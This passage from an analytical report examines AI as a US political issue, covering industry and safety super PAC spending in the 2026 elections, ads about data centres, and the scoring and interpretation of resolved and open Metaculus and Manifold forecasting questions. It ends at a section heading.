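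Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and he was the only candidate it had opposed by the primary. Super PACs on the safety side spent more than $19 million to help him, most of it from the Public First network. He lost the primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026, by 39 percent to 35 percent in Transformer's near-complete count.

Outside spending was roughly equal, at about $18 million on one side and $19 million on the other, including at least $10 million in support for Lasher from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Without Bloomberg's money, the losing side outspent its opponents by more than two to one. Lasher also had the endorsements of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Governor Kathy Hochul. He was a well-connected favourite and won by four points, so the result is not much evidence that voters rejected AI safety, or that Leading the Future's money decided the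 race.

Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him famous. On Kalshi, his chance of winning rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent on the day before the vote. Lasher's also rose, from 61 to 68 percent, because the rest of the field had faded. Bores's chance went from about a sixth of Lasher's to nearly half. The prices cannot separate the effect of the publicity from that of the $19 million or his own campaigning.

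Lasher's win was an odd success for the industry, because he supported a national moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he said he would take no cues from "the two big AI companies" that had shown such interest in the seat. According to NDTV Profit, the fight also cost Leading the Future another $25 million that Brockman had planned to give, which he withdrew after a backlash from OpenAI's employees. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

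### What the advertisements were about

Neither network usually campaigned on AI. Leading the Future's first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a Trump conservative and referred to investment in American technology, but never mentioned AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). According to NBC News, Think Big supported Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, both former members of Congress from Illinois, by praising their votes for the Affordable Care Act.

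The safety side did much the same. Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC told Manhattan Democrats in an advertisement quoted by NBC News that right-wing billionaires who "prop up ICE raids" were trying to buy the seat from Bores. ArcaMax quotes other AI-funded spots, including one praising Val Hoyle of Oregon for standing up to big pharmaceutical companies and one in which Trump vouched for Celeste Maloy of Utah. Leading the Future attacked Bores over his past job at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration authorities use.

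The strategists presumably chose these subjects because they expected them to win votes. A network can gain a grateful member of Congress without persuading any voters about AI, so a victory after such advertisements is almost no evidence of what the public thinks of AI regulation.

Candidates and other groups did advertise on one AI subject, data centres. They spent more than $45 million from January to August on advertisements that mentioned them in races for governor, House and Senate, according to figures from the tracking firm AdImpact in NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). The spending benefited Republicans and Democrats almost equally, and both parties' advertisements mostly complained about electricity bills and tax breaks. It was a small share of all political advertising, which AdImpact projected would total $11.6 billion for the whole election, according to Marketing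 Brew's *Ad spend on data center messaging surges ahead of midterms*.

Political advertisements about data centres became more critical during the year. Pew Research Center's *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (2026) used an AI model to classify 20,751 political advertisements that mentioned data centres, after checking the model against 300 that people had coded. The favourable share fell from 42 percent in January to 3 percent in October, while the critical share rose from 31 percent to 57 percent. In the last three months of the study, 30 percent of the advertisements discussed large corporations, 24 percent energy, 17 percent the environment and 15 percent water. Jobs came up disproportionately in favourable advertisements.

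Build American AI, a group tied to Leading the Future, took that line in Ohio, where it bought at least $2.54 million of television time. In one script, quoted by Truthdig, the group presented data centres as "electricians, engineers, manufacturers" and did not ask viewers to vote for anyone. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that the group claimed to have $50 million for such campaigns.

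Pew's list of topics does not include catastrophe, but Pew collected only advertisements that mentioned data centres, so it may have missed some about superintelligence. Still, none of the campaign advertisements quoted in these reports warns of extinction or of machines escaping control. Child safety was more common in candidates' stated plans for office than in the advertisements that reporters quoted.

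### The November results

Leading the Future, the industry network, had a higher win rate than Public First, but it had mostly chosen safe seats. NDTV Profit counted 41 winners among the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, with two races still undecided, against 10 of 17 for Public First. A group that backs 40 candidates who each already have a 95 percent chance of winning can expect 38 victories even if its support changes no votes. Sledge calculated that, a few days before the election, only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

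Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive general election race failed. Two super PACs close to it spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican who had taken over her late brother Lindsey's South Carolina Senate seat in July. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". An advertisement described in Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* told voters that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign". Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

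The industry's money may have hurt her by giving Andrews that line of attack. Yet Republicans lost across the country that night, including in Texas, where AI was one issue among many. The two networks' results suggest that party mattered more than AI policy. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either network lost. If voters had rewarded candidates for supporting AI safeguards, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's.

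Supporters of regulation still gained allies in Congress. Wiener won a House seat. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First had sent $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. Manny Rutinel of Colorado, another state legislator who had worked on AI law, also won. Colorado's best-known AI law deals with discrimination, so his win was as much a success for the critics who thought extinction was a distraction as for those who signed the Statement on AI Risk.

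Leading the Future could not rely on the winning candidates it had backed to share its position on AI. Byron Donalds, whose campaign for governor of Florida it had backed, supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI could cure cancer but could also "destroy our kids".

Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia whom NDTV Profit mentions as a possible 2028 presidential candidate, brought up extinction on election night. After his decisive re-election, he said that "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that their own AI risks human extinction. He used the warning to attack the people who issue it, alongside a wider complaint about inequality. This line of attack gives politicians a reason to mention extinction without having to convince anyone that it is likely.

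The new members may not be able to pass anything. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. His side needs only 41 senators to block a bill.

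## Forecasting questions that have resolved

Six forecasting questions about AI in US politics resolved between November 2024 and January 2025. Three were about the presidential campaign. Metaculus' *Will AI be meaningfully discussed by both candidates* (2023) and Manifold's *Will AI be a major topic during the 2024 presidential debates* covered the debates, while Manifold's *Will Kamala Harris talk about AI safety between now and Election Day?* covered anything Harris said in public. The other three were about the government. odelaney and PeterWildeford asked how many mentions there would be at White House briefings, and Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) concerned whether Biden's order would last. In *What credence will the US government assign to existential risk from AI*, Matthew_Barnett (2023) asked what official probability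 the government would give to an existential catastrophe from AI over 30 years.

| Question | Platform and opening date | What counted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the 2024 debates | Metaculus, 17 May 2023 | Both candidates discuss AI meaningfully | 0.7% at close, 31 October 2024 | No |
| AI as a major debate topic | Manifold | Two separate moderator questions on AI in one debate, or enough mentions by the candidates | 9% on 20 September 2024 | No |
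| Harris on AI safety | Manifold, by 31 July 2024 | She raises a specific safety problem | – | No |
| "Artificial intelligence" in 2024 White House briefings | Metaculus, 14 February 2024 | Number of mentions | 20.5 at close | 19 |
| Biden's 2023 executive order | Metaculus, 19 January 2024 | A president revokes or materially amends it before November 2028 | 88.5% | Yes |
| Government estimate of existential risk | Metaculus, 15 March 2023 | A probability, given before 2025 | 0.00655 | Ambiguous |

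Only the last question is directly about existential risk. The others could have resolved either way without anybody mentioning the survival of humanity.

### Barnett's criteria and the Harris-Trump debate

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who wrote questions for both sites, ran the Manifold market on the debates. About 2,800 people traded in it. Under his criteria, the market would resolve Yes if a moderator asked at least two separate questions about AI in a single debate between the presidential candidates. It would also resolve Yes if, within a single such debate, a candidate brought up AI in reply to a question about something else, every candidate talked about it at least once, and one of them said "AI" or a close synonym at least three times, with at least five seconds between mentions.

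Applied to the debate in Philadelphia on 10 September 2024, the criteria give these answers:

- Did a moderator ask two separate questions about AI? No, the moderators asked none.
- Did a candidate raise AI in reply to a question about something else? Yes. In Rev's *Harris vs Trump Presidential Debate*, the moderator asks Harris about tariffs, and she ends up mentioning the AI race.
- Did every candidate talk about AI? No. Trump replied about chips, then moved on to immigration.
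- Did anyone mention AI three times? No, Harris mentioned it once.

Only the third answer is open to dispute. *Kamala Harris attacks Donald Trump's tech trade plan during the debate* (Brice, 2024) reports that the candidates "briefly detoured" into how to win the global AI race, and a generous judge might count an argument about advanced chips as one about AI. The market would still have resolved No, because Harris was two mentions short.

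A moderator could have asked about human extinction without changing the result. Suppose ABC had asked Harris how she planned to manage the existential risks from AI, and then told Trump, "Same question to you." Barnett gives almost exactly this exchange as a clear example of what would not count, because the same question put to both candidates counts as one question. The second route would not have applied either, since it only covers AI that comes up under a question about another subject. ABC allowed two minutes for an answer and two for a rebuttal. Even if both candidates had spent all of that time on extinction, the market would have stayed at No unless a moderator asked a different question about AI.

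It was also possible to reach Yes without any mention of existential risk, as these invented debates show:

| What happens in the debate | Existential risk discussed? | Market |
|---|---|---|
| A moderator puts one question about existential risk to both candidates, who discuss it at length | Yes | No |
| A moderator asks about AI and jobs, and later about deepfakes | No | Yes |
| Asked about tariffs, Harris mentions the AI race three times and Trump says America leads in AI | No | Yes |
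| A moderator asks in one breath how to manage existential risk and whether to license AI companies | Yes | Yes |

The first and last cases differ by one clause in the moderator's question, because Barnett accepted two distinct questions even if the moderator did not wait for an answer to the first. He wanted to know whether AI as a whole was a major topic. The criteria suit that purpose fairly well, but they are a poor measure of attention to existential risk.

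Traders found other gaps in the criteria, which required "all" candidates to talk about AI but did not say who was a candidate. One trader asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. counted as a participant in a debate when he livestreamed alongside it and mentioned AI in his closing remarks.

Yes was still trading at 9 percent on Manifold ten days after the Philadelphia debate, when the question could resolve Yes only if there was another debate. If traders thought another debate had a 30 percent chance of happening, that price implied a 30 percent chance that the debate would meet the criteria if it took place. This looks too high, since the moderators had asked nothing about AI in two debates. But buying No at that price would have earned only about 10 percent in play money after nearly seven weeks, so traders had little reason to correct a small error.

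One trader argued that people who want the government to solve a problem should hope the problem stays out of the debates, so that it remains bipartisan and specialists can work on it quietly. The 2024 law on human control of nuclear weapons fits this argument, but Biden's executive order does not, because it became a party issue without any debate question about it.

### Measuring attention with a stopwatch

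Metaculus used a different method eight years earlier for *Will AI automation of jobs be essentially ignored*, a question about the 2016 debates between Hillary Clinton and Trump. It would resolve Yes if the candidates spent less than five minutes of about 270 on AI or robots replacing workers. Time stopped counting once a candidate steered the discussion back to jobs in general. According to the question's background, automation was a significant topic in technology circles but had played almost no part in the election so far. In the debates, Clinton and Trump argued about lost factory jobs mostly in terms of trade, which suggests that the question resolved Yes.

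The same share of the two 90-minute debates in 2024 would be 3 minutes 20 seconds. Harris's remark about AI lasted only a few seconds and was not about automation, so the subject would also have counted as ignored under the 2016 test. Measuring time would have handled the hypothetical four-minute exchange about extinction better than Barnett's criteria did, because the number of questions that prompted the exchange would not have affected the result.

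### What the Metaculus score adds to the final 0.7 percent

Metaculus opened its debate question on 17 May 2023, the day after Sam Altman testified to the Senate. According to a summary line on Metaculus, the community gave the event a 1 percent chance and the question resolved No. This doesn't show that the forecasters were far-sighted, because they had seven weeks after the second debate to get to 0.7 percent, and by then they knew what had happened.

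The question's baseline score covers the whole period. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the formula for a yes-or-no question is

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability given to the outcome that happened. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0, and certainty in the right answer scores 100. Each halving of p costs 100 points, so a forecaster who gave the outcome 25 percent scores −100. Metaculus calculates the score at every moment and averages it over the time the question is open.

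The community scored −24.9, so the average of log₂ p was −0.249 − 1 = −1.249, and

2^(−1.249) = 0.42.

The geometric mean of the probability on No was therefore about 42 percent, leaving 58 percent for Yes. A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the numbers, so very low values pull it down more than they would an ordinary average. The question resolved on 5 November 2024, after it had closed, so the calculation includes no adjustment for an early result.

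A negative average is possible only if the crowd favoured Yes at some point, since the score is positive whenever No has more than half. How long it favoured Yes is less certain. An invented history that comes close to the real score shows how this could happen:

| Period | Days | Chance of Yes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening to the first debate, 27 June 2024 | 407 | 65% | −51 |
| First debate to the second | 75 | 40% | +26 |
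| Second debate to closing | 51 | 0.7% | +99 |

Weighted by days, these scores average about −26. The crowd would have received about the same score if it had given Yes 95 percent for five months and 0.7 percent for the rest. The first history is more plausible, because nothing that happened in 2023 justified near-certainty about the debates. It would mean that for more than a year the crowd expected AI to come up in the debates, and changed its mind as they took place.

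The score is poor by the site's standards, as the median score across all resolved yes-or-no questions up to November 2023 was +17. Still, leaning towards Yes was defensible in May 2023, at the height of that spring's warnings.

Metaculus also gives each forecast a peer score, which uses natural logarithms to compare it with everybody else's. The community prediction scored +24.1. Since e^0.241 is 1.27, its probability on No was on average about 1.27 times the geometric mean for individual forecasters, which works out at roughly 33 percent. Individuals therefore leaned further towards Yes than the community prediction did. Part of the gap is mathematical, because a median usually scores better than a geometric mean. Some of the rest probably comes from forecasts that were never updated. A forecast stands until the forecaster changes it, so somebody who entered 80 percent in 2023 and never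 returned was still predicting a discussion of AI in October 2024. The community prediction gives old forecasts less weight.

### Biden's executive order and the cost of an early answer

The community last put the chance that the executive order would be revoked at 88.5 percent, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The community's baseline score was only 8.0, whereas a steady forecast of 88.5 percent would normally score 82.

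The score of 8.0 is low mainly because the question was scheduled to stay open until 1 November 2028. When a question resolves early, Metaculus scores the remaining time as zero. Without this rule, forecasters could raise their expected scores by claiming near-certainty of Yes at the start, since a revocation could resolve the question Yes in its first week but it could not resolve No until 2028. The order was revoked after 367 of the question's 1,748 scheduled days, or 21 percent, so a perfect forecaster could have scored only 21. Dividing 8.0 by 0.21 gives an average score of 38 while the question was open, which corresponds to a geometric mean forecast of about 65 percent for Yes.

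That was a sensible forecast for an election year. Trump had promised to cancel the order in December 2023, a month before the question opened. Imagine a forecaster who gave him an even chance of winning, a 95 percent chance of keeping the promise if he won, and a 35 percent chance that a Democratic president would materially amend the order by late 2028:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.65.

This forecast depended mostly on who would win the election. Opinions about AI affected it mainly through the chance that the order would be amended. The question resolved Yes because Trump revoked the order, but it would also have resolved Yes if a Democratic president had strengthened it.

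### Mentions, probabilities and the words Harris needed

The forecast for White House briefings was off by only 1.5 mentions. But the question stayed open until 1 January 2025, when forecasters could already look up most of the count, so the small error is weak evidence that anyone foresaw the total in February.

Barnett's question on the government's estimate opened a week before the date on the pause letter. The combined forecast from 22 people was 0.00655, or about two-thirds of one percent if the scale ran from 0 to 1. An official body can worry about a danger without publishing a probability for it. RAND's assessment, the natural place for such an estimate, left the likelihood deeply uncertain. The question resolved Ambiguous, so it provides no evidence on whether the forecast was too high or too low.

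The market on Harris and AI safety had the opposite problem, because its definition was so exact that a politician could easily fail to meet it. The market's creator first said that Harris had to discuss the concerns of AI safety researchers, not just say "AI safety". A trader asked for firmer criteria, and the revised version of 31 July 2024 relied on a paper by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner that sorts safety problems into three kinds: keeping a system within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, letting its operators understand it, and making it do what its designers intend. Harris could use her own words, but a general statement that AI systems must be safe would not count.

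These criteria did not require Harris to mention existential risk. The market could have resolved Yes if she had said that a bank clerk should be able to understand the software that refuses a loan. A strict judge could also have resolved it No if she had said only that AI might kill everyone, because that statement raises none of the three problems.

Some traders expected her to speak about it. One, who bought 350 units of Yes, pointed out that she had led on AI for the Biden administration and thought talking about it would be in her interest, though she would also have to defend Biden's regulation. The market resolved No on 5 November. By then, a trader had searched Google and found nothing more recent than her 2023 remarks. The search could have missed a brief remark at a fundraiser, but the result is consistent with how little she said about AI in her convention speech and debate.

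### The 2025 survey and Gallup's technology category

Forecasters also misjudged how much the public would care about AI after the election. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest ran a survey asking respondents to predict what share of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. Under the rule in Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, the answer would be the average of Gallup's four most recent monthly results.

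The median forecast was 2 percent, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the result as 0.625 percent. The share had been about 0.4 percent in late 2024, so forecasters expected it to grow about fivefold, but it rose by roughly two-thirds. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) lists education, crime and race relations among the issues at 2 percent in April 2025, so the typical respondent was predicting that technology would match those issues within a year.

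The figure of 0.625 is less precise than it looks because it depends on the number chosen for each of Gallup's asterisks, which mark shares below 0.5 percent. Four readings average 0.625 if three are asterisks counted as 0.5 and one is 1 percent, or if two are asterisks counted as 0.25 and two are 1 percent. Either way, the average is far below 2.

The 421 respondents differed from typical Americans. Most had some experience of AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Despite this concern, they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion rather than the $16 billion they expected. Their forecasts were close on most tests of AI ability. Epoch AI suspects that many chose a round number for the Gallup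 question without much thought. A few forecast more than 5 percent, some because they expected job losses and safety worries to alarm the public.

Smaller groups' forecasts were closer but still too high. The latest estimate on Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* was 1.15 percent. In February 2025, ten forecasters settled on 1.24 percent in a version for a Harvard student group on Metaculus (2025). In December 2024, a Manifold market with hardly any traders put the chance of a result above 2 percent at 34 percent.

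Some people who were deeply worried about AI avoided this mistake. AI Futures Project is known for warning that AI could soon escape human control, yet its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its own staff, who had helped create the survey, did particularly well on the Gallup question. They evidently judged the size of the danger separately from how soon voters would make it their top concern.

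### Questions that depend on a judge

The outcome of a Manifold market can depend heavily on one person's interpretation, as two other markets show. One of them, *Which famous people will name AI as an existential threat before 2026?*, opened after Pope Francis said in December 2023 that some uses of AI might endanger human survival. Its definition of an existential threat was close to Bostrom's, so discrimination and election tampering would not count.

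The market resolved Yes for Vladimir Putin and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In July 2025 it had Trump at 23 percent, Joe Biden at 20 and Harris at 19. Harris's London speech and Trump's podcast remarks did not clearly qualify, which may explain why their prices were low. A judge would have had to decide whether Harris's speech counted, since she gave it six weeks before the pope's statement, and whether Trump had named a threat by repeating other people's fears.

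The second market, Manifold's *AI a central issue in the 2026 U.S. midterms*, took its wording from a prediction by Forbes writer Rob Toews and was to resolve according to the verdict in his own review of the year. It stood at 63 percent in March 2026. A bot that bought Yes at 42 percent named the subjectivity of his verdict as the main risk, and one trader complained that nothing could prove the prediction false.

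Forecasting questions like these largely means predicting how the judge will read the evidence. The November exit polls could support either verdict, since data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the top issue. Toews had expected jobs to become the biggest political issue connected with AI, and did not mention extinction. The State of AI Report, an annual review, predicted that opposition to data centres would sway certain 2026 elections. It graded that prediction "Partial" before the elections took place, because critics of the centres had already won primaries.

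### How much the results say about skill

Metaculus warns that scores on individual questions are "not very informative", and only totals over many questions mean much. Six questions would be too few even if they were independent, and the three about the campaign were not. They all resolved No for much the same reason: the candidates and moderators rarely talked about AI.

Suppose one forecaster had given each of the three a 10 percent chance and another had given each 30 percent. If the questions were independent, three Nos would be

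0.9³ ÷ 0.7³ = 2.1

times as likely on the first forecaster's numbers as on the second's. That is already modest evidence of greater skill. If one common cause settled all three, the ratio falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or 1.3. The real ratio lies somewhere between, probably nearer the lower figure for the two debate questions, which depended on the same two evenings.

Metaculus (2023) linked its debate question to another on when concern about AI would go mainstream, asking for separate forecasts of that date depending on whether the candidates discussed AI. Anyone who overrated political interest in AI would tend to get both questions wrong, so counting both would not double the evidence.

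The errors were in the same direction. For at least part of the period, the Metaculus crowd leaned towards expecting AI to come up in the debates, and every forecast of Gallup's technology category was too high. People who forecast AI in their free time presumably follow it more closely than most voters do, and these two separate cases make it reasonable to suspect that they overestimate how soon everyone else will catch up. A forecaster who assumed that politicians would ignore AI could have got all three campaign questions right, but that assumption would have been little help in forecasting the executive order.

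## Forecasting questions still open

Forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold are still predicting how much AI will matter in US politics, and several of their questions run to the 2028 election or beyond. Only two of the nine questions in this table mention existential risk.

| Question | Latest dated forecast | Date | People | Names existential risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does concern about AI go mainstream in the US? (Metaculus) | Median 28 November 2026 | Nov 2025 | 77 | No |
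| Will a State of the Union address mention AI existential risk? (Metaculus) | 40% before 2030, 69% before 2040 | Nov 2025 | 62 | Yes |
| Will AI be at least as big a political issue as abortion in 2028? (Manifold) | 92% | June 2026 | 2,680 | No |
| Will AI rank at least as high as abortion in Gallup's poll in 2028? (Manifold) | 60% | May 2026 | – | No |
| What share will name AI or technology as the top problem in January 2028? (Metaculus) | 11.7% | July 2026 | 96 | No |
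| Will AI be among voters' top five issues before the 2028 election? (Manifold) | 64% | May 2026 | 52 | No |
| Will a 2028 candidate run on pausing or nationalising artificial general intelligence? (Manifold) | 16% | April 2025 | 18 | No |
| How many times will AI come up in the first 2028 debate? (Manifold) | – | – | – | No |
| Will Americans consider AI a bigger existential risk than climate change at the end of 2028? (Manifold) | 62% | July 2025 | 249 | Yes |

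All of these forecasts predate the November 2026 midterms, so some have probably moved since.

### When concern about AI goes "mainstream"

Metaculus' *When will concern about artificial intelligence go mainstream in the United States?* (2023) opened on 17 May 2023 and can stay open until the end of 2034. The forecast is hard to interpret without a definition of "mainstream". If half the public had to be more concerned than excited about AI, Pew's August 2023 poll would have settled the question. If half of voters had to call an AI issue a major factor in their vote, the midterm exit polls on data centres would settle it. If a tenth of the public had to name technology as the country's most important problem, no result so far would come close. The question was still open in November 2025, so its test is presumably harder than the Pew one. The title doesn't give enough detail to tell whether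 the midterms met it.

Forecasters kept moving back their median date during 2025, meaning the date they thought the event was as likely to come before as after.

| Date of forecast | Median | Time ahead | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | January 2026 | about 11 months | 72 |
| 5 July 2025 | 26 April 2026 | 295 days | 73 |
| 11 September 2025 | 14 August 2026 | 337 days | 74 |
| 18 November 2025 | 28 November 2026 | 375 days | 77 |

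The February and July figures are from the question's Metaculus page, and the later ones appeared beside odelaney and PeterWildeford's question on White House briefings.

A median that keeps receding looks like a run of failed predictions, but it can happen without anybody making a mistake. Suppose concern has a 5.6 percent chance of going mainstream in any given month, however long people have already waited. The chance that twelve months pass without it is

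0.944¹² = 0.50,

so the median is always a year away, and each uneventful month pushes it back by a month. The real median moved faster than that. Between 5 July and 18 November, 136 days passed and the median moved back by 216, so forecasters had also come to expect a slower rise in concern.

The November median was probably still too early, because at least a quarter of the Metaculus crowd's probability seems to have been on dates that had already passed. In the July, September and November forecasts, the date by which the crowd saw a 25 percent chance of the event was the moment of the forecast itself (2:15 a.m. on 5 July in the July forecast). Some people may have thought concern was already mainstream, but others had probably entered a forecast in 2023 and never updated it. Without that quarter, the November median would have been around August 2027, roughly midway between the published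 median and 28 April 2028, the date by which the crowd saw a 75 percent chance.

Until 31 October 2024, forecasters could also enter two dates, one if both candidates discussed AI meaningfully in the 2024 debates and one if they did not. A large gap between the dates would have meant that forecasters saw a debate on AI as a strong sign of wider concern, though not necessarily a cause of it. In Metaculus' *AI in 2024 Presidential Debates* (2023), one of the two forecasts has a median of 4 April 2026, only about three weeks before the main question's median as of July 2025. Because the candidates did not discuss AI meaningfully, nobody will find out whether such a discussion would have brought the date forward, and Metaculus can score only the other forecast, once the main question resolves.

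### A State of the Union address

Metaculus' *Will a U.S. President's State of the Union address mention the issue* is the most direct of the nine questions, because it resolves Yes only if a president raises existential risk in a major speech to Congress. The version for years before 2025 resolved No. In November 2025, the community forecast shown beside odelaney and PeterWildeford's question was a 40 percent chance of a mention before 2030 and 69 percent before 2040.

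These numbers imply something odd about individual speeches. Four annual addresses were due between that forecast and 2030. If each had the same independent chance of mentioning the risk, that chance was

1 − 0.60^(1/4) = 12 percent.

Ten more are due from 2030 to 2039. If the first four all leave the subject out, the chance that the next ten do too is 0.31 ÷ 0.60 = 0.52, which implies

1 − 0.52^(1/10) = 6 percent

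for each speech. Forecasters thus gave a speech in the 2030s about half the chance of one in the late 2020s, although most of them presumably expect AI to become more powerful. The independence assumption may explain this. Four speeches without a mention would be evidence that presidents avoid the subject, so forecasters would then lower their estimates for later speeches.

The speech in early 2029 would be a new president's first address to Congress, which is not formally a State of the Union. If the criteria exclude it, the implied chance for each of the other three speeches rises to 16 percent.

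A question about mentioning AI in general is much easier to satisfy. Orrery's *Will Trump say "AI" or "Artificial Intelligence" 2+ times*, which tracks prices on the prediction market Polymarket, shows the contract on the 2026 address at 100 percent, so he very probably did. The title of the Metaculus question on existential risk requires only that a president mention the issue. Trump might satisfy it by telling Congress that the danger is a hoax, as he posted in September 2026.

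Forecasts from small groups can change suddenly. A related Metaculus question covers when a president will make certain declarations about AI, including one labelled "AI as WMDs" (weapons of mass destruction). Its median moved three and a half years in two months, from January 2026 (15 forecasters) to July 2029 (16 forecasters). One new forecaster, or a few people revising their answers, may have caused the change.

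### AI compared with abortion

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander gave AI a 20 percent chance of becoming a bigger political issue than abortion by 2028. Manifold users can bet on a similar comparison in his market, *In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue*. He will settle it by considering how much people discuss each subject in elections, how much money goes to interest groups, and how much of the "political conversation" is about each.

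The market price rose from 53 percent in September 2024 to 77 percent in December 2025, when traders were discussing a remark by Alexander. He had written that if one took a certain survey seriously, AI was already the bigger issue and his prediction had failed. The price was 92 percent by 10 June 2026, according to Accrue's *Markets by Scott Alexander*. Some of that rise reflects traders' guesses about Alexander's opinion.

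In December a trader objected that the survey had listed AI as an option, and people had chosen it because it sounded important. He guessed that without a list about 1 percent would name AI as the biggest political issue, 5 percent climate change and 10 percent abortion. He was about right on AI, but Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that he greatly overestimated abortion. These are Gallup's 2026 results for its technology category and for abortion:

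| | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | under 0.5% | 1% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Abortion | 1% | under 0.5% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Technology was already at least level with abortion in three of these seven months. Manifold's Gallup version of the question could therefore resolve Yes in 2028 even if almost nobody names either. If nine of 1,000 people surveyed named technology and eight named abortion, AI would rank higher, although at least 983 had named neither. With so few people involved, the result could also depend on whether the market uses one month or an average, and whether it counts two figures that both round to 1 percent as a tie.

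In September 2024, traders gave the two abortion questions almost the same probability, with the Gallup version at 54 percent on Manifold. The Gallup version reached 75 percent in April 2026 and fell to 60 percent in May. By then, Alexander's market and a third version based on funding were both above 80 percent. AI looks strongest relative to abortion on measures that include money, which is unsurprising after the super PAC spending of 2026. Alexander's list leaves out single-issue voters, and a trader on Manifold pointed out in March that abortion has such voters and AI does not.

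In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* estimated that 11.7 percent would name AI or technology as the most important problem in January 2028. In September 2026, immigration received 10 percent and the economy in general 11 percent, so AI would have to rise from 1 percent to the level of the country's largest issues in sixteen months. The estimate had been 19.3 percent in August 2025. The main reasons participants posted all support a lower number. One was that technology had stayed below 0.5 percent for three years. Forecasters overestimated the same Gallup category for 2025, and they appear to be making the same mistake on a larger scale.

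The Metaculus estimate is also hard to reconcile with Manifold's 60 percent. If technology has an even chance of exceeding 11.7 percent, its chance of at least matching abortion's 1 percent should be well above 60 percent. One of the two forecasts is probably wrong, unless their criteria differ much more than they appear to.

Manifold's *Will AI be among the top 5 most important issues for voters* relies on a different kind of Gallup survey, in which people rate how important each issue is to their vote. AI could rank high in this survey while staying near 1 percent in the monthly poll. It could also miss the top five simply because Gallup leaves it off the list. The question's criteria include job losses and autonomous weapons as well as AI safety.

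### Candidates, platforms and debates in 2028

Manifold's *Will an American presidential candidate in 2028 run on a platform* seems closer to existential risk, because many people who campaign about extinction want a pause in AI development. To count, a candidate must regularly call in public for a pause in developing artificial general intelligence, or for a significant form of government ownership or control. The candidate must also take part in a major-party primary debate, or poll above 3 percent in at least two reputable general election polls after the start of 2028.

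The criteria's examples of qualifying statements include a call for a Manhattan Project for AI. A candidate who wanted to build superintelligence before China could therefore make this market resolve Yes without ever mentioning a danger from the technology itself. A candidate who repeatedly warned that AI might kill everyone and demanded government approval before each powerful model's release would not meet the criteria, because they exclude support for approval without government ownership.

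The 16 percent price is from April 2025, when only 18 people had traded. It looks low for late 2026, because both parties will have open primaries with many candidates, and only one candidate needs to adopt such a policy. If 20 candidates took part in debates and their chances were equal and independent, a 16 percent chance that at least one would adopt such a policy implies less than a 1 percent chance for each.

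In Manifold's top-five market, "platform" means one candidate's positions. None of the political questions that Manifold listed with it in May 2026 were about the 2028 Democratic or Republican platforms. The only listed question about a party platform concerned a hypothetical party campaigning for AI rights.

One open question is how many times AI will be mentioned in the first presidential debate of 2028. It was mentioned once across the two general election debates of 2024. A higher count in 2028 would not necessarily show more attention to existential risk, since a single question about data centres could produce a dozen mentions without any of them concerning humanity's survival.

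### How little a general question reveals about existential risk

The high price on Alexander's market can be misleading for anyone interested in extinction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that a presidential nominee will discuss AI existential risk in a 2028 debate, and accepts the 92 percent chance that AI will be as big an issue as abortion. Make the most generous assumption, that nominees will discuss the risk only if AI does become that big. When the forecaster learns that the market has resolved Yes, the 20 percent can rise to no more than

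0.20 ÷ 0.92 = 22 percent.

A nearly certain event gives almost no new information when it happens. A No would be more informative, because under the same assumption it would reduce the 20 percent to zero.

Manifold's *By end of 2028, will AI be considered a bigger x risk* does cover existential risk, by comparing public opinion on AI and climate change. Because it measures belief, it could resolve Yes without the subject affecting anyone's vote, or because Americans had become less worried about the climate. One trader compared a poll in which 46 percent were concerned that AI would cause human extinction with another in which 39 percent thought climate change was likely to cause it. People can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, so the polls do not show which danger Americans thought greater. If no suitable poll turns up, the market's creator will decide subjectively.

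### Whether the 2028 primaries will turn on AI caution

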